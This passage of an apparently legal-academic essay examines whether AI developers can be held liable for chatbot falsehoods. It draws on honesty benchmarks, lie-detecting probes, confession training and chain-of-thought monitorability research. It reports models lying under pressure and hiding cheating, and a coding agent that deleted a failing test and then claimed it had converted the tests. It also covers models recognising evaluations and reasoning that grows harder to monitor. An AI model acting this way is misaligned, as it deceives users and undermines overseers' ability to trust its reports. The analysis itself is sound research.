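A developer that never thought of testing its model has not deliberately avoided anything. But suppose an engineer proposes checking 20 of the model's accusations against small businesses. If 60% of such accusations are false, the sample will contain at least six false ones about 99.8% of the time. A manager who refuses such a small test, and writes that he does not want the results to come out in a lawsuit, has taken a deliberate step to avoid learning about the errors. His reason also suggests that he expects the test to find false accusations.

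The caterer would still have to show how unreliable the defendant thought the model was, because general awareness of errors was not enough in *Walters*. If the defendant expected most of the model's accusations to be false, his refusal to test it is strong evidence. The refusal resembles the newspaper's failure to play the tapes in *Harte-Hanks*, although the tapes concerned the story in dispute and a test of the model might never have included the caterer.

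Deleted logs are weaker evidence of belief because the developer deletes them after the chatbot has answered. They could help show avoidance if the developer deleted them so that staff would not notice the same falsehood recurring. But developers have good reasons to delete conversations, including their users' privacy. A 30-day limit on keeping logs shows very little if the developer adopted it years earlier, but looks suspicious if it was introduced a week after the caterer complained. In *Ayinde*, Forey had followed a senior colleague's advice to delete the list from which she said she took her cases. The judges asked her regulator to investigate but did not treat the deletion as proof that she had known the cases were fake.

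The caterer may gain more from the rules on lost evidence. If a company fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records needed for a lawsuit, and intended to deprive the other side of them, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company. That could help her prove who saw the story and what the company knew.

Ignored complaints are the closest parallel with *Mata*. An employee who reads the clerk's confirmation and lets the chatbot continue is in the same position as Schwartz after he failed to find *Varghese*. An unread complaint is more ambiguous. A developer with a backlog of 40,000 messages may have hired too few people, which suggests negligence. A manager who tells staff not to open messages about invented crimes is deliberately avoiding them, and probably has a good idea of what they say.

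The bring-home requirement limits how far the caterer can combine these facts. If one manager refused the test and another suspected that the accusations were mostly false, neither manager meets both parts.

### Where the analogy with the lawyers fails

Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make inquiries before he signs, so LoDuca broke the rule by filing a brief whose cases he had not read. Under *St. Amant*, a publisher facing an actual malice claim has no such duty. The caterer therefore cannot rely on the missing test alone, the way the judge could rely on LoDuca's missing research. Even in court, the consequences depend on who failed to check. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on people who represented themselves and filed invented cases.

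The lawyers also had much less to check than a developer does. Avianca had named seven cases, and Schwartz could have looked them all up in an afternoon, whereas a developer's chatbot may answer millions of questions in a day. A complaint about the caterer narrows the developer's task to something like Schwartz's, but a newspaper article about hallucinations in general does not.

A developer's duty to correct also differs from a lawyer's. Schwartz and LoDuca had to withdraw their brief once they learned that the cases were fake. American defamation law does not generally make a developer liable for failing to track down the bride and correct an answer she has already read. As in Starbuck's case, what matters is whether the model repeats the false statement in later answers.

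A company that built a model and warns its users about hallucinations cannot answer a complaint by claiming it did not know the model could make things up. In this respect a developer is in a worse position than Schwartz, who could say, with some plausibility at first, that he had mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine and did not know it could invent a case.

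## Experiments on whether a model represents its own statement as false

The judge in *Mata* worked out what Steven Schwartz had believed from what he had read, what he had searched for and how his story changed. A court cannot do the same with a language model, but experts can test a model in ways they cannot test a witness, by putting the same question to it a hundred times, varying the wording, and measuring its internal activity while it answers.

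When the dealership's chatbot wrongly tells a buyer that the red hatchback has never been in a crash, it may have had no information about the car and produced what sellers usually say, or it may have misread the car's file. It may also have read the file correctly and denied the crash anyway because its instructions stressed sales. Only the last case resembles lying, but the buyer reads the same sentence in all three.

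Researchers distinguish honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if its assertions are true, and honest if it asserts only what it internally represents as true. A model that misreads the file is honest but inaccurate. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that developers often measure accuracy and call it honesty, which makes a model look more honest whenever it learns more facts.

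### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

MASK is a set of 1,500 test cases from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. Each case concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The researchers ask about the proposition neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they also ask two related questions. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict.
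2. In a separate conversation they give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
3. A second model reduces each answer to a definite position, and a program compares them. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, the researchers count a lie.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
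|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie, though the statement is true |
| Conflicting | Below 5% | Counted as inaccurate | Not counted as a lie |

MASK scores accuracy on the model's answers to neutral questions, so a model can be accurate and still lie. In about a quarter of the cases, the instructions contain the true facts, so the researchers skip the neutral questions and assume that the model has the information, as they would with a chatbot given the hatchback's file.

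ChatGPT's invented lawsuit against Mark Walters probably belongs in the last row of the table, since neither he nor the journalist could get the same story twice. MASK does not count such an answer as a lie. *Derry v Peek* is stricter with human speakers, since a mere lack of belief is enough to make a false statement fraudulent. MASK is also looser than the law about intent. It uses scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, but it does not separately check whether the model was aiming to mislead, which a claimant in deceit would have to prove about the defendant.

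### MASK results from 2025 and 2026

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models often evaded the question, so none of those shown was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1) and lower on honesty (−0.60).

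The labels are fairly reliable. On a sample of 150 cases, human reviewers agreed with the automated process 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its answers afterwards, outside any role the scenario had given it. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases they had marked as clearly honest or dishonest.

Later models vary much more. Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, reports the percentage of 500 unpublished cases in which a model did not lie. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 43% and Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, about 95%. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief both raise the score, and together they make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a June 2026 preview of an independent project, describes tests of seven newer models. Most continued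 the old pattern, but two were far more honest than expected given their computation and were also at or near the top for accuracy. Making models more capable therefore does not inevitably make them dishonest under pressure.

MASK scores from different sources are hard to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports using a modified version of the test, and xAI corrected the result in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publication.

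A MASK score is a rate measured under artificial pressure, so it cannot show why a chatbot gave one buyer a false answer. But the buyer's expert could adapt the method by loading the same version of the model with the same instructions and file, then asking neutrally whether the file records a crash. If the model answers yes 20 times out of 20, a misreading is an unlikely explanation for the false answer. If it answers yes 11 times and no nine times, a misreading is quite likely. The expert can run this test only if the dealership kept the conversation and the developer can still run that version of the model.

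Role-play complicates the results because a model that writes a false press statement on request may be writing fiction, as a novelist does, rather than deceiving. The replication's author plans further work to separate deception from following instructions. A claimant would often not need to prove which it was, because a person who asks a model for a false press statement and then issues it has a guilty mind of their own.

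### Probes and what they detect

MASK infers a model's belief from its answers, but researchers can also look for it in the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. Researchers record these numbers for many replies that they have labelled honest or dishonest, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart without changing the model. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and converts the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

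These experiments first require someone to label which replies are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This sensibly excludes ignorance, but a probe trained on such lies may not detect lies told without instructions to deceive.

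*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) found that probes for detecting lies did much worse on new datasets. It measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Three of the five probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score on the two new datasets combined was 0.722.

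Nearly all of the poor results came from one of the new datasets, Roleplaying, where the deception lies in the content of the answer. The best score there was 0.706, compared with 0.992 on AI Liar, where the instructions before the answer determine whether it is deceptive. The training data resembled AI Liar. It paired honest and deceptive samples in which only the instructions differed and the answers were identical, so the probes may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive. If so, they would be least reliable in the dealership's case, where nobody told the chatbot to lie. Another group's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a much larger model, and the study suggests that size may explain the difference.

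*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. The probe scored 1.000 every time. But every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so a probe that only recognised the game would have scored just as well.

A court would also need a cut-off score above which an answer counts as a lie. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which is about probes for harmful requests, found that a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

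Such errors matter more because lies are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them lies, and a probe flags 80% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers. It flags 16 lies and 98 honest answers, so only 14% of the flagged answers (16 ÷ 114) are lies. A flag on the answer about the hatchback would justify a closer look at the file and the instructions, but it would not prove much on its own.

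A probe can find information in a model's activity that had no effect on the answer, much like the facts Judge Devlin described as pigeon-holed in a person's memory. Researchers can test for this by changing the activity and checking whether the answer changes. Ren and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models so that their internal activity moved closer to the pattern that honest prompts produce. The models' honesty rose by 6.6% and 13.1%, which suggests that this activity affects how often a model lies, though the models still told many lies.

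### Training a model to confess

Ordinary models are unreliable when asked whether they represent their own statements as false, though asking would be much simpler than running experiments. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

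OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to be more candid. After the model answered, the researchers asked it to list, in a second output, the instructions it should have followed and assess whether it had followed them. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

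In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure, but it printed "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences as if it had counted them. It then wrote in its confession that the counts were wrong. A person who did this would come close to fraud under the *Restatement*, because he would be claiming a basis for the counts that he knew he lacked.

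The average chance that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it did not confess would be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations (4.4 ÷ 20).

OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not registered. Confessions are therefore more useful for detecting lies than for detecting hallucinations, since a model that has no information contradicting an invented lawsuit has nothing to confess. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that when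 a model reports no problem, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. A claimant would mostly be checking admissions, which is easier because an admission that the model ignored the car's file can be compared with the file.

### What introspection research implies for Starbuck's "admission"

OpenAI rewarded its model for describing its own conduct accurately, while Anthropic has studied whether models can report on their internal states at all. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes experiments first published in 2025, argues that conversation alone cannot settle this question, because a genuine report and a plausible invention look the same. To know the right answer in advance, Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation.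 He then checked whether the model reported something unusual and named the concept.

Claude succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, and it often added details that the researchers could not verify. Models also describe their ordinary processes wrongly. In an example from the science website FirstPrinciples, Claude adds 36 and 59 and may explain that it used the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, although its internal activity follows a different, approximate method.

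These results are a further reason to discount the "admission" that Robby Starbuck attributes to Google's AI. Most of the reports Lindsey tested failed even though they were about a state inside the model at that moment, and the "admission" was about what Google's managers had intended. The confessions made by OpenAI's model do not help Starbuck either, because they cover whether its last answer followed its instructions, and nothing suggests that Google had trained its model to make them.

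A chatbot's account of its own design should therefore count in court only as a lead to documents or testimony that could confirm it.

### Reasoning records as evidence

A model's written reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation because the model writes it before the answer and uses it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers mostly reward the final answer in training and do not directly grade the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

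Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that it had converted the tests. This is very clear evidence that the true information was available when the model composed the false statement. The vending agents' plans for inventing prices are evidence of the same sort.

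A model's written reasoning often correlates with its real process but is not guaranteed to reflect it, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The gap between the two appears to be growing. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. A team at OpenAI including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, likewise expects reasoning to become harder to rely on as models grow more capable.

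Courts should therefore treat reasoning records differently depending on which side they help. A record that shows the model working out a false price is still strong evidence that the model did not simply misremember the price. A record without such reasoning is weak evidence of an innocent mistake, and it gets weaker as newer models become able to do that reasoning without writing it down. A dealership should not be able to defeat the buyer's case merely by producing a record that never mentions the crash.

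The record must also survive until trial. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report AI safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue more generally that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so also makes it harder to scrutinise, because that undermines accountability. In fraud cases, though, even a complete record would not be enough for the claimant to prove a company's guilt.

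### From a model's representation to a company's knowledge

Suppose the buyer's expert tests the model properly and finds that it answers neutral questions about the crash correctly every time, that a well-tested probe flags its denial, and that its reasoning mentions the crash. These results would be good evidence that the model represented its statement as false.

Even if a model represents its own statement as false, it does not follow that anyone had knowledge in the legal sense. The legal test is what a defendant or its agents knew, and a model is neither. The representation can also be wrong. The table above includes a model that asserts a true statement while representing it as false, and nobody can know that a true statement is false.

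The expert's measurements also do not show that the dealership knew the answer was false. The expert took them a year after the sale, so nobody at the dealership had them when the buyer read the answer. They resemble the unread stories in the newspaper's files in *Sullivan*. A court could treat the model's information as the company's own, as Diamantis proposes, but that would be a new rule of attribution, and experiments cannot settle whether a court should adopt it.

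A company's own test results are different because people read them. Suppose the developer runs 200 trial conversations in which the file records a defect and the instructions stress sales, and the model denies the defect in 130. That is 65%, give or take about 7 percentage points, so the developer can be confident that the model lies more often than not in this situation. If the manager responsible reads the report and releases the model to car dealers unchanged, she expects most answers of this type to be false. That is much closer to serious doubt about the buyer's answer than anything Walters proved about OpenAI. If the model had denied the defect in only four of the 200 conversations, she would have had good reason to trust the next answer.

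But she works for the developer, and the dealership probably made the statement to the buyer. Under *Armstrong v Strain*, the buyer cannot combine her knowledge with the dealership's statement. The results would count against the dealership if the developer had sent them to the dealership's sales director and he had put the chatbot on the website anyway.

xAI provides a real example of published test results. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong, the company reported that its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 was dishonest in 71.9% of MASK cases, above the 50% limit in its own safety framework, and released it. The company reasoned that people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", which sounds remarkably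 like the tort of deceit. A claimant's lawyer would certainly quote it. Unlike a chatbot's "admission", it is a statement by the company's staff about something they measured.

It would still prove less than it seems to, because researchers who use this definition mean that a model's answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, and xAI does not concede that anyone at the company knew of a particular falsehood. The figure also comes from scenarios written to induce lying. It would be weak evidence about a programmer's ordinary question, but stronger evidence about a business that gave the model private facts and pushed it to present a false story, because MASK tests that situation directly.

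Good results are also open to doubt, because models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice. The post criticises the company for not estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour. If a manager relies on a clean test to show that she honestly believed a model's answers, the other side will probably ask whether the model had recognised the test.

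A company could also run a probe on every answer its chatbot gives. The software might send the denial about the hatchback even though the probe flagged it, leaving the company with a warning that no employee read. But if a product manager gets a weekly report showing that a quarter of the answers about crashes were flagged, and staff check a sample and find that most of the flagged answers are false, she has reason to doubt the next flagged answer before any customer complains.

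## What each mental-state rule rewards developers for doing

A manager who never asks for reports on her chatbot's false answers has less reason to doubt its next answer than one who reads those reports every week. If a company is liable only when its staff doubt the chatbot's answers, developers have a reason not to ask for reports. Other fault rules also have side effects, and a simple calculation makes them easier to compare.

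### A model of the developer's choice

A developer's expected liability for a year can be written as

expected liability = *N* × *f* × *h* × *p*

where *N* is the number of statements its model makes, *f* is the share that are false, *h* is the average harm per falsehood, and *p* is the chance that the developer has to pay for any given falsehood. The mental-state rules mostly affect *p*.

All the figures that follow are invented. A chatbot makes 10 million statements about named people in a year, and 1% of them are false. The average falsehood does $100 of harm, because most hurt nobody and a few cost somebody a job or a contract. The total harm is therefore $10 million. Every $1 million that the developer spends on honesty training halves the number of falsehoods. (For now, "honesty training" includes anything that makes the model assert fewer false things.)

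| Spending on training | False statements | Harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 50,000 | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | 25,000 | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $3 million | 12,500 | $1.25 million | $4.25 million |
| $4 million | 6,250 | $0.625 million | $4.625 million |

Counting everybody's losses, the best amount is $3 million. A fourth million would prevent only $625,000 of harm.

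Under strict liability, a developer that had to pay for every falsehood would spend $3 million. But many victims never find out what a chatbot said about them, and others cannot afford to sue. If the developer pays for only half the harm, it does best by spending $2 million, which brings its total cost, including damages, to $3.25 million, compared with $3.625 million if it spends $3 million. In general, the first million is worth spending only if the developer pays for more than 20% of the harm, the second only above 40%, and the third only above 80%.

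A negligence rule can give developers a better incentive than this. Suppose a court considers $3 million of training reasonable because each additional million up to that point prevents more than $1 million in harm. A developer that spends $3 million then owes no damages, so it pays less in total than if it had spent $2 million and been found negligent.

This depends on the court choosing the right standard. If the court follows industry practice and the leading companies spend $1 million, the developer will also spend $1 million, and $5 million of harm will remain. If the claimant brings no expert, as in *Walters*, the developer may not have to spend more than it already does. The result also depends on a negligent developer paying for all its falsehoods. A court might make it pay only for those that better training would have prevented, which is roughly the effect of the test the NYU clinic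 proposed. A developer that spent $2 million would then owe damages for 12,500 falsehoods instead of 25,000. Its total expected cost would be $2.625 million, so it would again stop at $2 million.

If the developer is liable only after notice, and 5,000 of the 100,000 falsehoods repeat an accusation that somebody has already disproved in a complaint, the expected liability is $250,000. A million dollars of training would save only $125,000 of that. A complaints team and a filter that together cost $100,000 and stop 90% of the repetitions would save $225,000. The developer therefore corrects what people complain about and does no extra training.

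If nobody complains, the developer's staff know that about one statement in 100 is false, but not which ones. Under a rule that requires actual knowledge, the developer then owes nothing and spends nothing.

| Rule | Developer's best choice | Its total cost | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, half enforced | $2 million of training | $3.25 million | $2.5 million |
| Negligence, with a $3 million standard | $3 million of training | $3 million | $1.25 million |
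| Liability after notice | Filter and complaints team | $125,000 | $9.55 million |
| Actual knowledge | Nothing | $0 | $10 million |

Different figures would change the exact amounts, but developers will usually do little training under the last two rules because those rules impose no liability for most falsehoods. The actual malice rule is therefore unlikely to improve chatbots. This is not a reason to abandon it for newspapers, because the Supreme Court adopted it to protect public debate and accepted that some injured people would go uncompensated.

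### When it pays not to measure

The developer in the last row can do something worse than taking no action. Suppose 50,000 of the chatbot's statements summarize documents it could not open, and 40,000 of these summaries are false. A $100,000 test would reveal the problem. Refusing requests to summarize such documents would cost the developer $300,000 in lost business.

If the responsible manager reads the test results, she will expect most of the summaries to be false. If she then leaves the feature on, claimants have good evidence of actual malice. If half of them succeed, the company faces $2 million in damages, so switching the feature off would be cheaper. But the company could also avoid these damages by never running the test. That saves it $400,000, while other people suffer $4 million of harm that it could have prevented.

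The doctrine of willful blindness only partly corrects this, because it does not apply to a manager who has never wondered whether the summaries are accurate. If a manager believes that most of them are false and forbids the test to avoid confirming it, the company risks the $2 million even without the test. Running the test is then cheaper if claimants have more than a 20% chance of proving what she did.

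Notice helps too, since the staff can learn much the same thing from a hundred well-documented complaints about invented summaries as from the test. But many of the people the chatbot describes falsely will never see the summaries, so they won't complain.

Negligence gives the opposite incentive, because a company cannot plead ignorance if a reasonable one would have run the test, and a careful company would spend $400,000 to prevent $4 million of harm. Under strict liability, the test results do not affect what the developer owes, so it gains by looking for errors that are cheap to fix. American defamation law combines these incentives. A developer that wants to limit its liability has more reason to test its model's statements about plumbers than those about senators, who have to prove actual malice.

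Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of testing by protecting companies that find their own mistakes, as Texas does for violations of its AI statute. It would be sensible to make this protection depend on fixing the mistakes. Otherwise, the manager could learn that 80% of the summaries are false, change nothing, and still be protected.

Developers run many such tests and publish unflattering results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false, if it judged that they would do little harm. The same month, Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) reported a similar disclosure and said it made the question of who pays for an AI's misbehaviour more urgent. A company that cared only about minimising liability would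 probably have published neither. Engineers need measurements to improve a product, and some customers want to see them. The legal incentive may have more effect on what staff write down, or on whether a test uses real people's names.

### Warnings and refusals

A general warning notice is much cheaper than training. Suppose liability is strict and half enforced, and a notice costing $50,000 persuades enough judges to reduce *p* from 50% to 10%. Even the first $1 million of training then costs the developer more than it saves. If the developer uses the notice instead of training, its total cost falls from $3.25 million to $1.05 million, but the harm rises from $2.5 million to $10 million unless readers become more careful. Readers would have to avoid three quarters of that harm for the notice to protect people as well as the training did. The notice under ChatGPT's text box probably has much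 less effect than that.

Judge Cason gave such notices considerable weight in *Walters*, but the Munich judges gave a similar argument almost none. Under the model, the Munich approach appears better for general notices. A warning attached only to a doubtful answer deserves more weight, partly because the developer must first train the AI model to identify doubtful answers.

A developer can also avoid falsehoods about named people by having its model refuse all questions about them. Suppose each true answer is worth $1 to the reader and each answer earns the developer 20 cents. Refusing would cost the developer $2 million in revenue, which is less than it would pay for training and damages under strict liability, or for training alone under negligence. It would therefore have the model refuse under either rule.

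The refusal wastes about $5.5 million. With $2 million of training, the true answers would have been worth nearly $10 million to their readers, and $2.5 million of harm would have remained. The developer refuses because it pays for half the harm but collects only a fifth of the benefit. Those who lose out include a homeowner who wants to know whether a builder has a fraud conviction. Strict liability for every false statement about a person therefore looks unattractive unless the damages are modest or courts can penalise needless refusals.

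Under a notice rule, complaints would cost this developer only $125,000, which is too little to justify refusing all such questions. The rule could still lead the developer to block individual names, as happened with ChatGPT.

It would be better if models refused only when they were likely to be wrong, but developers have often graded them in a way that discourages this.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of why models invent facts and why later training does not stop them. The first stage of training teaches a model to reproduce patterns in text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if every date in the text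 was correct.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Under the usual scoring, a model that guesses on 100 questions with a 30% chance of being right on each will average 30 points and make about 70 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" to all 100, it scores zero.

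They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but one that is 60% confident should not:

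| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Liability works like the penalty in this table. In the earlier example, each answer earns the developer 20 cents, and a false one costs it an expected $50 under strict liability enforced half the time. The developer therefore wants the model to answer only when the chance of error is below 0.4%. If it counted everybody's gains and losses, with $1 for a true answer and −$100 for a false one, it would accept up to about a 1% chance of error. Under a knowledge rule, the penalty is zero as long as the staff know nothing about the answer, so the developer earns more if the model always guesses.

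The group tested its argument in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, answered 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction was not due to less knowledge.

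In a second experiment, four leading models each answered every question twice and gave no answer if the two responses disagreed. This check reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer that wanted the highest accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one point. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

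The experiment shows how a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It does not measure how much such scores have influenced developers' training. Also, real users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

### How scores have changed

Developers now pay more attention to wrong answers. According to the 2026 paper, Anthropic reports a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still hallucinated.

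An independent test gives a similar picture. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when it subtracted wrong answers from right ones on difficult questions. It has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers but has a lower score:

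| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 2 |

When Fable 5.1 does not get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about 69% of the time. Carbon does so 11% of the time, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, only 4%. A student who intends to check every answer might prefer Fable, but a dealership whose customers will rely on the answers should probably choose one of the Google models. (Artificial Analysis publishes Fable's accuracy, both net scores and Carbon's 11% rate. The other figures follow from those.)

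The improvement has not been steady. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

These figures do not separate the effect of the law from the effects of customers and reputation. The scores improved while American developers had little reason to fear a lawsuit over a falsehood nobody had complained about, which suggests that the law was not the main cause. Some corrections are easier to connect to legal threats. For example, the Hamm clinic changed its chatbot after a warning letter, although it would also have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

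### Which rules reward honesty

Suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 falsehoods are honest errors, 65,000 are guesses that the model represents as neither true nor false, and 5,000 are lies. Accuracy training reduces the errors and some of the guesses by giving the model better information. Honesty training, in the strict sense, teaches the model not to lie and to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

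If each falsehood still does $100 of harm and half the claims succeed, the developer's expected liability is:

| Rule | Honest errors | Guesses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.5 million | $3.25 million | $0.25 million |
| Knowledge, counting only what staff know, with no tests or complaints | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Knowledge, counting the model's information as the company's | $0 | $0 | $0.25 million |
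| Lack of belief, as in *Derry v Peek*, judged by the model's information | $0 | $3.25 million | $0.25 million |

Strict liability rewards whatever removes the most falsehoods for the money. That includes teaching the model to say "I don't know", but a developer might do very little about lies because they are rare. A negligence rule rewards precautions that a court can see and understand, such as checking an answer against its cited source, which mostly improves accuracy. It would also reward honesty training if experts testified that careful developers do it. A notice rule rewards filters, which make the model neither more honest nor more accurate in general.

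The current knowledge rule, in the second row, does not reward honesty training. It could even discourage a developer from running an honesty test such as MASK.

The rules in the last two rows reward honesty directly. They would require courts to attribute a model's information to the company. Diamantis proposes one way to do this, and Gervais and Nay propose another. The developer would then owe nothing for honest mistakes, and the higher damages available for fraud would give it more reason to train the model not to lie.

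But attribution would create a new way to benefit from ignorance. Under the third rule, a dealership would be better off if nobody gave its chatbot the accident reports, because a chatbot without the true information cannot contradict it. The fourth rule largely prevents this by treating a baseless guess as dishonest too. Developers would also have a reason to train models to omit incriminating steps from their written reasoning, which would deprive courts of some of their best evidence. A court that adopted either rule should therefore be suspicious of a developer that had made its model's reasoning harder to read.

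### A legal duty to tell the truth

Some harmful statements would never lead to a lawsuit under any of these rules. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million people a slightly misleading account of a historical event, and the average reader is 20 cents worse off. The total harm is $2 million, but nobody will sue over 20 cents, so *p* is zero even under strict liability.

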